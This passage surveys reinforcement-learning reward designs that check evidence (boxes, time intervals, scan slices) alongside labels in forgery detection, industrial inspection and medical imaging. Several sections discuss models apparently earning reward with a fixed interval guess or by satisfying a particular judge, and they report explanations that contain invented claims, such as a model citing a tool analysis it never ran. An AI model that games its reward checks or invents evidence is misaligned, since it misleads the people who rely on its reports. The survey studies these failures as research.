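This holds for every group. If M responses have the right label, their evidence scores add up to Mq, because q is their average. The M differences e − q then add up to zero, so the total stays at M. The researchers also prove that q is the only constant with this property. Subtracting b instead would give a total of M + M(q − b), which equals M only if b = q.

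They also prove that a response with the right label always earns more than one with a wrong label. The reward for a right label lies between 1/M and 2 − 1/M, and it is lowest when the response has bad evidence and all the other right-label responses have good evidence.

These guarantees apply to the raw rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which differences in evidence raise from 0.43 to 0.60 in the example. Liu, Lu and colleagues note that this division does not change the order of the responses, but it does weaken the signal against wrong labels. Their rewards are still 0.75 below the average, but their advantage is −1.26, which is 27% weaker than the −1.73 from a label-only reward. Adding the scores gives an advantage of −1.41, so redistribution preserves less of the label signal than adding does in this group.

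The effect can be larger when labels are more accurate. If seven of the eight responses have the right label and three of those seven also have correct boxes, the response with the wrong label gets an advantage of −1.54, compared with −2.65 under a label-only reward.

A response with the right label can also get a strongly negative advantage. If five of the six "defective" responses box the scratch and the sixth boxes the reflection, the sixth gets an advantage of −1.08 and the responses with the wrong label get −1.39. Training then discourages the sixth response even though its raw reward is higher than theirs.

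When the right-label responses all have good evidence or all have bad evidence, e equals q for each of them, and the method becomes a label-only reward. This helps early in training, because the model can keep learning the label before any of its boxes are correct. But if all six "defective" responses box the same reflection, they all get the full reward.

Redistribution also needs at least two right labels in a group, since it compares their evidence. The researchers show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average push towards better evidence is proportional to

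G · p − 1 + (1 − p)^G

where G is the group size and p is the probability of a right label. This is the expected number of right labels beyond the first. For groups of eight, it is 0.23 when the model is right 10% of the time, 3.0 at 50% and 7 at 100%. The model therefore learns little about evidence while its labels are mostly wrong.

In their experiments, redistribution improved video detection compared with a label-only reward. They did not train models with adding or gating, so the argument for redistribution over those designs is only mathematical.

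### Calculating an advantage for each score

A developer could keep the penalty for wrong labels at full strength by not dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this on a model learning to use software tools, with one reward for using the tools correctly and another for following the required format. Across five runs, the model never learned the format, whereas a model trained with ordinary GRPO produced it 76% of the time. The test did not involve redistribution, but it suggests that leaving out the division can make training with several rewards unstable.

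Their own method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each score and adds them, as Cao and colleagues did with consistency. In the example, the label advantages are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, as in label-only training, and the box advantages are +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. The sums are +2.31, 0 and −2.31. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger.

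The ratios here are the same as for simple adding, because the label and the boxes happen to vary by the same amount. The two methods differ when one score varies much less than the other, because calculating their advantages separately gives both equal influence. This can help the model learn from small improvements in its boxes, but it can also exaggerate trivial ones. If four boxes have an IoU of 0.80 and four have 0.82, their evidence advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had missed the scratch and four had found it.

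Kancheti and colleagues use separate advantages with a minimum target for each quality score. For example, the program increases the weight of the consistency advantage if the average consistency in a batch is below 95% and reduces it if the average is above 95%. They count consistency only for right answers, because otherwise the model could meet the target with wrong answers that follow from its reasoning.

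This method reached 67.2% accuracy with 1.7% inconsistent responses, better on both measures than the mild and strict gates. With fixed weights, accuracy was 66.3% and inconsistency 1.1%, so adjusting the weights accounts for less than half of the accuracy gain over the answer-only model. Both versions also used a third quality score, for which a judge model checked each sentence of the reasoning against the image. The version that used only consistency still reached 66.2% accuracy, so separate advantages seem to help even without it.

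### Training the label and the evidence as separate tasks

*OmniVerifier-M1* argues that a model learns evidence poorly when the evidence reward depends on the label. What the paper calls joint training has this dependence: when an image doesn't match its description, a correct verdict earns the accuracy reward only if the box around the error has an IoU of at least 0.6.

When the verdict is wrong, the gate removes everything the model could have learned from the box. If the verdict is right with probability p, the average update from the evidence shrinks to p times its size without the gate. The random zeros also add noise. The study defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average update divided by the variance of the updates, and shows that

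ratio with the gate ≤ p × ratio without the gate

A model that is right 65% of the time therefore keeps at most 65% of the ratio it would have without the gate. That still leaves a substantial amount of evidence training, and even a model guessing between two equally common labels would keep up to half. But p, the chance of a correct label, can be much lower on the inputs that need evidence. In tests by Liu, Lu and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3.5-9B recognised only 6.6% of the fake videos in one benchmark, so a gate would have blocked nearly all evidence learning at first.

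The inequality is only a rough guide. Its proof assumes that a correct verdict and a good box are unrelated, but an obvious error in the image probably makes both easier. The proof also leaves out how GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

To remove the gate, the researchers copied all the mismatched images into a second task and mixed the two tasks during training. The reward depended only on the verdict for the original images and only on the box for the copies. In the table, ViVerBench tests verdicts, and RefCOCO tests whether a model can find an object from a description. The last test measures how often the model located the error in 200 synthetic examples not used in training.

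| Model and test | Before training | Joint training | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B, ViVerBench | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.668 |
| OmniVerifier-7B, RefCOCO | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| OmniVerifier-7B, locating errors | 0.290 | 0.545 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ViVerBench | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RefCOCO | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, locating errors | 0.375 | 0.665 | 0.780 |

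Compared with joint training, separate tasks clearly improved the boxes but improved verdicts by less than one point. The copies made each training batch 50% larger, so the researchers repeated the comparison with batches of equal size. Separate training still led on ViVerBench by 0.6 and 0.8 points. This comparison also lacked a label-only version.

The separate design also no longer requires a single response to get both the label and the evidence right. For the metal part, the model would judge whether the part is defective in one task and draw a box around the defect in the other. The label task would still give all six "defective" responses an advantage of +0.58, including the four that mistook a reflection for damage. The box task can improve the labels only if what the model learns about finding scratches carries over to the label task.

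### Testing what the model sees before training its reasoning

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, use a gate to combine separate tasks. In their method, PEARL, the model answers small questions about an image before it is trained on the main question. GPT-4.1 wrote the small questions from the main question and its answer, and a rule can check their short answers. For the metal part, the small questions might be how many bright lines cross the surface and which corner they are in.

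The model answers the whole list five times without reasoning, and the program averages the scores. If the average is zero, the program skips the main question in that step. Otherwise, it multiplies the advantages for the main question by the average or by 0.5, whichever is smaller. An average of 0.2 reduces the update to a fifth of its size, while 0.6 and 0.9 both reduce it to half. The model also trains on the small questions, with a weight of 0.1.

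The gate is lenient, since one correct answer to a small question in any of the five attempts opens it. It also sets the same multiplier for every response about a photograph. If the model answers the small questions well, responses to the main question that describe a reflection as damage get the same multiplier as those that describe the scratch.

On six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% on average with ordinary GRPO. Also training on the small questions raised this to 45.8%. Changing the question filter and removing the drift penalty raised it to 46.7%, and adding the gate and the multiplier raised it to 47.9%. When Zhang and colleagues set the weight of the small questions to zero, the full method scored only 44.8%, so most of the improvement depended on training the model to answer them.

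Replacing GPT-4.1's short lists of questions with longer ones based on a detailed description of each image lowered the average from 47.9% to 45.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from questions about details relevant to the task than from broad coverage of the image. For the metal part, a question about the bright line would then be more useful than several about the background.

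## Forgery detection: the most direct comparison of the two rewards

Researchers have to train the same model with and without an evidence check to measure what the check adds. *OmniVerifier-M1* had no label-only version, but Liu and colleagues trained one for *VidForensics-M1*, their detector of AI-generated video. They compared three rewards: one for the label alone, one for the label and a written explanation, and one for the label and the time interval of the forgery.

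### The training videos

The fakes are the spliced clips described earlier, in which a generator replaced a known segment of a real video. Three open generators produced 45,000 of the fakes, and two commercial ones produced the other 5,000. With the matching real clips, the training set contains 100,000 videos.

Each fake shares its people, setting and camera work with a real clip in the set, so the model can't learn to tell fakes from real clips by subject. This pairing should also help the label-only version, which makes the comparison a fairly demanding test of the evidence rewards.

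All three versions started from Qwen3.5-9B and trained on the data once with DAPO. A 4-billion-parameter model judged the written explanations, and a rule checked the intervals against the IoU threshold of 0.7. Both evidence versions redistributed the reward among responses with the right label, as described earlier.

### Results on real and fake videos

ViF-Bench, the main test, contains equal numbers of real and fake videos. F1 here combines the share of fakes the model caught with the share of its "fake" verdicts that were right. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the share of fakes caught.

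| Reward | Accuracy | F1 | Fakes caught | Real videos called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.1% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Label only | 72.5% | 69.8% | 63.4% | 18.4% |
| Label and written explanation | 76.6% | 74.0% | 66.8% | 13.6% |
| Label and time interval | 82.8% | 81.0% | 73.2% | 7.5% |

Training on the labels raised accuracy by 26.4 points, which is 72% of the best version's total gain. Some of that increase was easy to achieve, because the untrained model hardly ever answered "fake" and training on balanced labels quickly corrects this.

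The interval reward added another 10.3 points, and the written explanations added about four. With the interval reward, the model caught more fakes than the label-only version and raised fewer false alarms, so it had not simply become more likely to answer "fake". False alarms fell even though the program never scored evidence on real videos. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the evidence reward teaches the detector to look for actual flaws instead of features that merely tend to accompany fakes.

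The evidence versions may also have had more to learn from, because an evidence reward can still rank the responses in a group when all the labels are right.

The interval version was more accurate than the label-only version on all 19 sets of fakes in ViF-Bench, which are divided by generator and method. Its lowest accuracy on any set (81.3%) was above the label-only version's highest (77.0%). Some of the test generators are closely related to those used in training, but the interval reward also added 12 points on videos from Sora-2, which is not closely related to any of them. However, Liu and colleagues used a single base model and report one result for each reward, so the size of the gain could differ with another model or another training run.

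### A second benchmark with only fakes

The researchers also tested the models on the fake videos in GenBuster-Bench. One part comes from eight generators that supplied no training videos, and the other was collected "in the wild". The table shows the share of fakes caught.

| Model | Eight unseen generators | Videos from the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.4% | 26.7% |
| Label only | 83.4% | 75.0% |
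| Label and written explanation | 87.1% | 82.8% |
| Label and time interval | 93.5% | 94.2% |

The interval reward helped most on in-the-wild videos, where it added 19 points to the label-only result. For comparison, GPT-5.5 detected 61% of these videos without special training.

A program that always answered "fake" would score 100% on this test, so a high score can be misleading. DeepTraceReward, an earlier detector, caught 90% of the wild fakes, well above the label-only model's rate, but it labeled about 94% of the real videos in ViF-Bench as fake. The GenBuster-Bench results are therefore convincing only when combined with the lower rate of false alarms on ViF-Bench.

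### Did the model learn to find the forged seconds?

The study evaluates the models' labels much more thoroughly than their evidence, and it reports no average IoU for any of the trained models. In one example it shows, the version trained on intervals finds the false segment and describes the flaws sensibly, while the version trained on explanations describes flaws but marks the wrong seconds.

Liu and colleagues write that they chose the segments at random, but in six of the ten sample videos in the paper's appendix, the false segment runs from 1.20 to 3.40 seconds, and in the other four it is close to that. A model that always answered "1.2 to 3.4 seconds" would pass the check on all ten.

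Ten samples may not represent 50,000 fakes. If they do, the model could have earned the interval reward with a fixed guess, without looking for the forgery. But then nearly every response would have had correct evidence, and the redistributed reward would have been the same as a label-only reward. So a fixed guess would not explain the 10-point gain in accuracy, unless the model learned something useful before settling on it.

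The test videos also differ from the training videos. Text-to-video generators produce a whole clip, so many of the fakes in ViF-Bench have no splice to find. The interval reward must therefore have taught the model something useful beyond locating splices, such as how to better recognize generated footage.

### Why the rule beat the judge here

Rewarding intervals checked by a rule gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than rewarding explanations checked by a judge, with higher accuracy on all 19 sets. In the *OmniVerifier-M1* experiments, the same kind of comparison gave nearly equal results. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

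The simplest explanation is that the models learned different amounts. Training with either kind of evidence raised accuracy by less than two points in *OmniVerifier-M1*, so the difference between the two could only be small. In *VidForensics-M1*, both versions gained more than 30 points.

The written references may also have been less reliable for videos. When a picture contradicts its description, the error is usually easy to name, such as two cups where the description asks for three. A generated video can have many flaws, so the reference might mention a warped hand while the model describes a flickering background. Both may be right, but the judge would probably find no match, and the model would lose reward even though its evidence was valid.

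The version trained on explanations may also have had fewer training videos. The researchers removed fakes whose reference explanations seemed unreliable, along with the matching real clips. They don't state how many videos were left or whether the other versions used the same reduced set.

A rule is not always the better way to check evidence. *SER* (2026), a study of questions about videos, argues that box overlap is often a poor measure of evidence, because several regions may support the same answer and a small shift of a box can change the reward a lot. Its method instead gives a model judge the marked region and the correct answer. The objection to overlap is weak for *VidForensics-M1*, where there is one false segment and the researchers know its exact limits. A rule is probably most useful for this kind of evidence, although no study here has varied the number of valid locations while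 keeping everything else the same.

### Evidence rewards in other forgery detectors

Three studies of still images also report accuracy with and without an evidence reward. In *ForgeryVCR*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect edited photographs with forensic tools, such as one that maps uneven compression. In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 22 such tools and called the system ATAR. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for medical scans in which image editors had added or removed lesions.

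Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the studies used different models and test images.

| Study | Evidence reward | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | time interval, checked by a rule | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | explanation, checked by a judge | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | boxes, checked by a rule | 79.4% | 73.4% |
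| Tan and colleagues | named regions, checked by a judge | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | quality of the reasoning, checked by rules and a judge | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | boxes, checked by a rule | 99.0% | 99.2% |

**ForgeryVCR** is the clearest counterexample. Even its basic label reward credits a correct "fake" answer only if the model also draws at least one box, though the box can be anywhere. When Wang and colleagues added a reward for the position of the boxes, the model located edits better, with average IoU rising from 0.47 to 0.50, but its accuracy fell by six points. They describe this as a conflict between the two goals.

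The weights may have contributed, since a correct label earned one point and perfect boxes earned two more. In the earlier example of eight responses about the scratched part, four have the correct label, "defective", but box a reflection. With these weights, their advantage would be −0.23, compared with +0.58 under a label-only reward. Training would then discourage correct labels that came with bad boxes.

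The researchers then added a third reward, given for using a tool only if the model also judged a real image correctly or located an edit with an IoU above 0.5. Accuracy rose to 82.6% and IoU to 0.53. They did not test the tool reward without the box reward, so it is unclear whether the box reward helped the final system or still hurt it.

**ATAR** describes edited regions in words, such as "the tiger in the center". A judge sees the image with the edited area marked and decides whether each description matches. The program then calculates F1 from these decisions. Tan and colleagues have the judge make only yes-or-no decisions rather than choose scores on a scale.

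Without this reward, the model called too many images forged, and its accuracy fell below the 71.1% it had before reinforcement learning. The reward probably prevents this because, on an authentic image, the model receives it only if it names no edited region, so a false alarm loses more reward than it would under the label reward alone. Replacing the separate rewards with a single overall score also lowered accuracy, to 72.4%.

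Accuracy on MedForge is already close to 100%, so the box reward could improve it only slightly. The reward added 0.22 points, or about 66 of 30,000 test scans, and a version that gave only the label did slightly better than the full system, at 99.4%. Chen and colleagues also trained the system without scans from four of the ten editing models, which lowered its accuracy to 93.9%. Testing the box reward under those harder conditions would have been more informative, but they did not report doing so.

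The MedForge check is also lenient. It measures how much of the edited area the box covers but not how much else the box contains, so a box around the whole scan would get the highest possible score. The trained model's average IoU was only 0.31, compared with 0.29 for training without the box reward.

An ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributes, can also mislead if the component has several parts. In *LogicLens*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of forged text in images such as receipts and official notices. Removing its "grounding reward" lowered a combined score for detection, location and explanation from 68.9 to 66.8, and detection accuracy from 91.4% to 90.0%.

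But in LogicLens the grounding reward includes the reward for the right label, along with rewards for the number and position of the boxes. Without the grounding reward, the model was rewarded only for its format and for how closely its explanation resembled a reference. The 2.1 points are therefore the joint effect of checking the label and the boxes, so we can't tell from them how much checking the boxes added.

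### A verifier trained on human judgements

A developer can also combine a rule with a learned check. In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect AI-generated images by zooming in on suspicious regions and listing visible flaws, each with a box and a description.

To build the training data, Deng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro propose flaws in 8,000 fake images. Three people judged each proposal, accepting it only if the description matched the contents of the box and the flaw was specific to AI generation. "Smooth skin", for example, fails the second test because it also occurs in retouched photographs. The annotators accepted about 75% of the proposals by majority vote. The researchers used the votes to train a second model, the Evidence Verifier, which estimates how likely people are to accept a given flaw.

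Half of the evidence reward comes from a rule that compares the boxes and words with the accepted references, and the other half comes from the verifier. The model loses one point for each flaw that the verifier scores below 0.5. Of the remaining flaws, only the two with the highest scores count, and the second counts half. The model therefore gains nothing by listing many doubtful flaws.

| Share of the evidence reward from the verifier | Accuracy | IoU with the reference boxes |
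|---|---|---|
| 0% (rule only) | 98.6% | 0.252 |
| 25% | 96.2% | 0.318 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 0.311 |
| 75% | 91.0% | 0.260 |
| 100% (verifier only) | 98.4% | 0.195 |

The mixture located flaws better than either check alone. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they rise and fall as the verifier's share increases, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were larger than the 0.6 points separating the equal mixture from the rule. The experiment also had no label-only version, so it compares ways of checking evidence but does not show whether checking it improved the labels.

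The human judgements were useful even before reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the rejected flaws from the supervised examples, accuracy on images from ten newer generators and on real photographs rose from 87.6% to 89.4%. The model recognised more of the real photographs (88.3%, up from 83.6%) but slightly fewer of the fakes. Examples that treat ordinary features as signs of forgery apparently make a model more likely to mistake real photographs for fakes.

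### Right verdicts with invented evidence

An evidence reward can improve what a detector reports without making its labels much more accurate. In ATAR, the reward for reasoning depends on whether the model chose a suitable tool, described the tool's output correctly and reached a verdict that follows from the evidence. Removing this reward lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Tan and colleagues then had a judge examine the explanations for 200 images. For forged images that the model had labeled correctly, 7.2% of explanations contained at least one invented claim when training included the reasoning reward, compared with 21.6% when it did not. The figure was 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training. Some of Gemini's explanations cited a compression analysis, although it had no tool to run one.

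The same model judged these explanations and scored the reasoning during training, so ATAR may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Three people also rated 50 of the explanations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which quality they were rating. This agreement makes it more likely that the reward reduced invented evidence, though perhaps by less than the judge's scores indicate.

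## Industrial inspection and medical images: checking where the model points

A typical task in industrial inspection is deciding whether a metal part is scratched, while in medical imaging it may be deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. In both fields, people usually need to know where the problem is before they can act on the answer, so developers have rewarded models for pointing to the right place. Several studies also trained a version rewarded only for its answers, which shows whether checking the location also improves the answers.

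### Why a yes-or-no answer gives little to learn from

If every response in a group gives the same answer, a label-only reward produces no update. In *AD-FM*, Liao and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Qwen2.5-VL write six responses to each of 500 photographs from MVTec, a standard collection of product images. When only the answer was rewarded, all six responses earned the same reward in 41% of the groups. Before training, the model was right on 62% of MVTec photographs. If it had had the same 62% chance of being right on every photograph, only about 6% of the groups would have had equal rewards, so it apparently gave the same answer every time for many photographs.

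When the reward also scored the number of boxes the model drew, the share of uniform groups fell to 15%. Scoring the position of the boxes as well lowered it to 11%. But in the groups that were no longer uniform, all the answers still agree and only the boxes differ. Training on these groups improves the model's answers only if learning to locate defects also helps it recognise them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAD*, ran a related test without any training. They marked defects in the test photographs with the correct boxes, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose from 55.9% to 70.6%. Boxes from a separate defect detector lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The correct boxes may have revealed the answer, because a sound part has no defect to mark. Still, the detector's result suggests that unreliable boxes don't help.

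### Rewarding a location, a type and an answer

In *IAD-R1*, Li and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to report defects in a fixed format. For the scratched part, a model would write its reasoning, a location such as "top right", a type such as "scratch", and the answer "yes". For a part without defects, it would write only its reasoning and the answer "no".

The models first learned this form from 2,900 supervised examples. A larger model wrote the reasoning in these examples by comparing each photograph with one of a defect-free product, and people removed the poor examples. Reinforcement learning then used 3,000 more questions. The training photographs showed 30 kinds of product, and the tests used six other datasets.

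The program adds up to four rewards:

- accuracy: 1 point for the right answer
- consistency: 1 point for the right pattern of tags
- location: 1 point for the right cell of a 3×3 grid
- type: 0.3 to 1 point, depending on how closely the named type matches the reference

The location and type rewards apply only to parts that really are defective, so a response can earn up to four points for a defective part but only two for a sound one. This doesn't in itself favour the answer "yes", because GRPO compares only responses to the same photograph.

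It is unclear whether a response with the wrong answer can earn the location and type rewards. Li and colleagues write that the answer has to be right, which would be a form of gating, but their formula requires only that the part is defective. Suppose one response correctly describes a scratch at the top right and then answers "no", while another answers "yes" but gets the location and type wrong. By the formula, the first earns three points and the second earns two, so training would favour the wrong answer. With gating, the first would earn only the point for its tags. Responses that describe a defect and then answer "no" are probably rare after supervised fine-tuning, because the examples give a location only for defective parts.

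A label-only control started from the same fine-tuned models but rewarded only the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on the six test datasets, with sound and defective parts counting equally.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Then label-only reward | Then all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 82.7% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | 65.8% | 63.4% | 72.5% |
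| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 73.1% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 85.9% | 78.5% | 86.1% |

The four rewards gave accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the label-only reward. But label-only training lowered every model's accuracy, and this decline accounts for most of the difference for the two LLaVA models. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the four rewards added only 1.1 and 0.2 points for the LLaVA models, and about 7 and 4 points for the Qwen models.

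Li and colleagues attribute the decline to sparse rewards and to a label-only reward that can't distinguish clear from confused reasoning. Sparse rewards could explain why a model doesn't improve, but a group of answers that provides no signal doesn't make the model worse. The control also lacked the format reward that label-only training usually includes, so some of its answers may have become unreadable to the program. If so, the control was unusually weak, and the comparison overstates the benefit of checking the evidence.

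The researchers also tested the rewards in different combinations on the 3-billion-parameter model. Adding only the location reward to the accuracy reward raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 75.0%, and adding only the type reward raised it to 76.1%. Rewarding the defect type therefore helped at least as much as rewarding its location. The tests measured yes-or-no answers, so they don't show whether the model became better at locating defects.

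The extra rewards could not replace supervised fine-tuning. When trained with all four rewards but without the supervised stage, the smallest model scored between 49.9% and 51.6% on every dataset, about the same as guessing. Li and colleagues report that most models trained this way came to favour one answer.

### Is it the location or just the variation?

Liao and colleagues had their model mark suspicious regions with boxes, examine those regions more closely, and then answer. Their position reward uses generalised IoU, which takes the ordinary IoU and subtracts the share of empty space in the smallest box that would contain both boxes, so a near miss scores higher than a distant one. A box of the right size drawn 10 units below the scratch scores −0.08, and the box around the reflection scores −0.94, although both have an ordinary IoU of 0.

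The program also rewards the right number of boxes. For a part with no defects, it gives a small reward for drawing exactly one box, wherever it is, to encourage the model to examine something before it answers. So a box doesn't always mean that the model has found a defect.

This study has a label-only control that uses the same data and model, and a second control that adds random numbers to the reward. All the trained versions used the three-step response. Accuracy is the average over four inspection datasets.

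| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 51.0% |
| Answer only | 69.8% |
| Answer and random numbers | 70.2% |
| Answer and boxes | 73.2% |

The random numbers make rewards differ within a group but carry no information about the photograph. They added only 0.4 points to the label-only result, while the boxes added 3.3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the defect, although the variation in rewards may be needed to use that information. The boxes' advantage over random numbers also depended on the dataset. It was 5.0 points on MVTec-LOCO, which includes many structural and logical defects, but only 0.3 on GoodsAD.

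Liao and colleagues also trained the full system on MVTec alone and tested it on four other datasets. Average accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.6%. They don't report results for a label-only version on this test, so we can't tell from it whether rewarding boxes helps a model inspect unfamiliar products.

### When the answers already teach the location

A box drawn around a long diagonal scratch contains mostly undamaged metal. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the photograph into a 24×24 grid, and their model writes out which cells contain the defect. For a defective part, the location reward is twice the F1 score between the marked area and the actual defect. For a part without a defect, the reward is 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 otherwise.

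The researchers trained the model on the same data with and without this reward. The last column of the table is the average score on multiple-choice questions about the defect and the product.

| Training | Sound or defective | Location (F1) | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 81.7% | 15.0% | 69.8% |
| Then rewards for format and answer | 90.5% | 21.4% | 78.3% |
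| Then rewards for format, answer and location | 90.1% | 23.3% | 79.1% |

When Zhao and colleagues removed the location reward, the model was slightly better at telling sound parts from defective ones and still achieved about three quarters of the gain in locating defects. When they removed the answer reward instead, the location score was only 17.4%. The answer reward therefore improved the locations more than the location reward did.

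The reinforcement learning data in this study had about 1,100 questions on 293 images, or nearly four per image, so the answers gave more information about each image than a single label would. A developer who can ask several checkable questions about each image may need a location reward less than one who has only a yes-or-no label.

### What a region adds to a diagnosis

A CT scan consists of many cross-sections, called slices, and a small tumour may appear in only a few of them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-MRL* that a model can correctly report a tumour after mistaking a blood vessel in an irrelevant slice for one. If the model names a slice or marks a region, a radiologist can check the finding without searching the whole scan.

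Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, trained models on 2.61 million questions from nine clinical fields. The model writes its reasoning, draws boxes around the regions that support it, and gives a diagnosis. The reward is

R = 0.6 · diagnosis + 0.2 · overlap + 0.2 · auxiliary

The diagnosis score is the F1 between the conditions the model lists and the correct ones. The overlap is the IoU between the diseased area and the model's best box. The auxiliary part includes a reward for drawing a box for every condition named. Without the auxiliary part, a correct diagnosis with a box that misses the diseased area entirely earns 0.6, while a wrong diagnosis with a perfect box earns 0.2.

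The trained model's boxes had about ten times the IoU of other open models' boxes and were about as good as those from OpenAI's o4-mini. For datasets without outlines of the diseased area, another model supplied the references.

Dai and colleagues' main experiments compare training algorithms and include no version without the box reward. Giving more weight to rare and difficult fields raised the average F1 for diagnoses from 0.200 with GRPO to 0.286, but this score doesn't measure the accuracy of the boxes. The results can't show whether the box reward improved the diagnoses, or how much of the higher IoU came from the reward rather than the training data.

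One of their examples shows why the two scores can differ. The model correctly noticed a pacemaker, which belongs to the category "support devices", but incorrectly gave the diagnosis "No finding".

### Naming the slice that shows the tumour

The *E-MRL* model reads a whole CT scan of the liver, pancreas or kidneys, writes a report, and names the slice that best shows the tumour. A copy of the model then sees only that slice and describes it. The reward is

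R = 0.3 · tumour + 0.5 · details + 0.2 · slice check

The first score is 1 if the report is right about whether there is a tumour. For the second, a language model judges whether the report gives the right size, location and enhancement pattern (how the tumour takes up contrast dye). For the slice check, the judge compares the copy's description with the reference report, and a rule subtracts up to 0.3 if the slice number is wrong.

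The rule compares two windows of three slices, one around the chosen slice and one around the reference. If the model is off by one, the windows share two of the four slices they cover, so the IoU is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.15. The full penalty lowers the total reward by only 0.06, because the slice check has a weight of 0.2. A bad choice lowers the reward more if the copy can't find the tumour in that slice.

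Li and colleagues added the rewards in stages, starting each time from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The version rewarded only for correctly identifying whether a tumour is present is a label-only control. The last two columns are averages over the three organs, and a slice counts as correct if it is within one slice of the reference.

| Reward | Tumour present or absent | Details and slice together | Right slice |
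|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 83.6% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Tumour | 85.6% | 55.6% | 52.5% |
| Tumour and details | 87.0% | 64.8% | 59.4% |
| Tumour, details and slice check | 87.9% | 67.5% | 63.7% |

Label-only training made the model better at recognising tumours but slightly worse at describing and locating them. The evidence rewards improved both description and location. Together, these rewards raised accuracy 2.3 points above label-only training, and the slice check contributed one of those points.

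The choice of training scans may have put the label-only version at a disadvantage. The researchers selected about 2,000 scans for which the fine-tuned model had got the details or the slice wrong. If the model already recognised the tumour in many of these scans, it could learn little more from a label-only reward. The scores for details are less reliable than those for slices, because the same language model judged the details in both training and testing, while the reference slices came from outlines of the tumours.

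### Right diagnoses without enough evidence

In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reaches the right diagnosis without gathering enough evidence. Their 8-billion-parameter model acts as the doctor in simulated consultations based on published cases of rare diseases. Over 20 to 30 steps, it questions the patient, orders tests, asks specialists to interpret the results, and gives a diagnosis.

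The model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly. In 32.5% of cases, it both made the correct diagnosis and gathered at least half of the supporting test evidence, so about one in eight correct diagnoses came from an investigation that missed more than half of this evidence. The gap was larger in *FEVER*, where over a third of the correct labels lacked the right evidence, but *FEVER* required a complete set of evidence sentences.

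The training reward already encouraged thorough investigation:

R = diagnosis · (0.1 + 0.9 · √coverage)

Coverage is the share of available image records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report. The reward for a correct diagnosis is 0.1 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, 0.74 with half and 1 with all of them. A wrong diagnosis gets no reward, regardless of coverage.

The two percentages describe the same trained model, so they can't show whether this reward narrowed the gap. Accuracy was 12.4 points higher than after supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the coverage reward from that of the rest of reinforcement learning. Separating them would require a version trained on the same cases and rewarded only for the diagnosis. The stricter figure also measures whether the model obtained the evidence, but a model can order a test and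 ignore the result.

### The cost of marking regions

Drawing a region takes longer than giving a label and often requires an expert. Zhao and colleagues note that detailed annotations are scarce in industrial inspection because making them requires knowledge of the field. Liao and colleagues avoided new annotation by deriving boxes from existing outlines in public datasets, and the *E-MRL* team did the same for slices. Zhan and colleagues needed more manual work, with annotators separating published medical figures into more than 24,000 panels and recording what each one showed.

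Reinforcement learning may need only a few hundred or a few thousand marked images, which limits the time spent marking them. If an inspector took 30 seconds to draw a box, 3,000 boxes would take 25 hours. A radiologist would need far longer to outline a tumour through many slices of a scan. Supervised examples may also need marked evidence.

A developer can save time by accepting rougher reference locations, such as the nine grid cells in *IAD-R1*, or by creating artificial defects. *DifferAD-R1* pasted textures onto photographs of undamaged phone covers, so the location of each defect was already known. The model trained on these images and on edited everyday photographs, without any real defects. Its average IoU on real defects was 37.7%, up from 30.1% before this training. The reward scored only the format and the box, so this result doesn't show whether checking the location improves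 a separate label.

Experts can also disagree about where a defect ends. Suppose a second inspector draws a box around the scratch with a margin of 10 units on every side. The two inspectors' boxes have an IoU of 0.67, so the second inspector's answer would fail a threshold of 0.7. In the *DifferAD-R1* test images, some bearing defects have no clear boundary. The researchers excluded the most ambiguous images, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out cases that a factory would have to judge.

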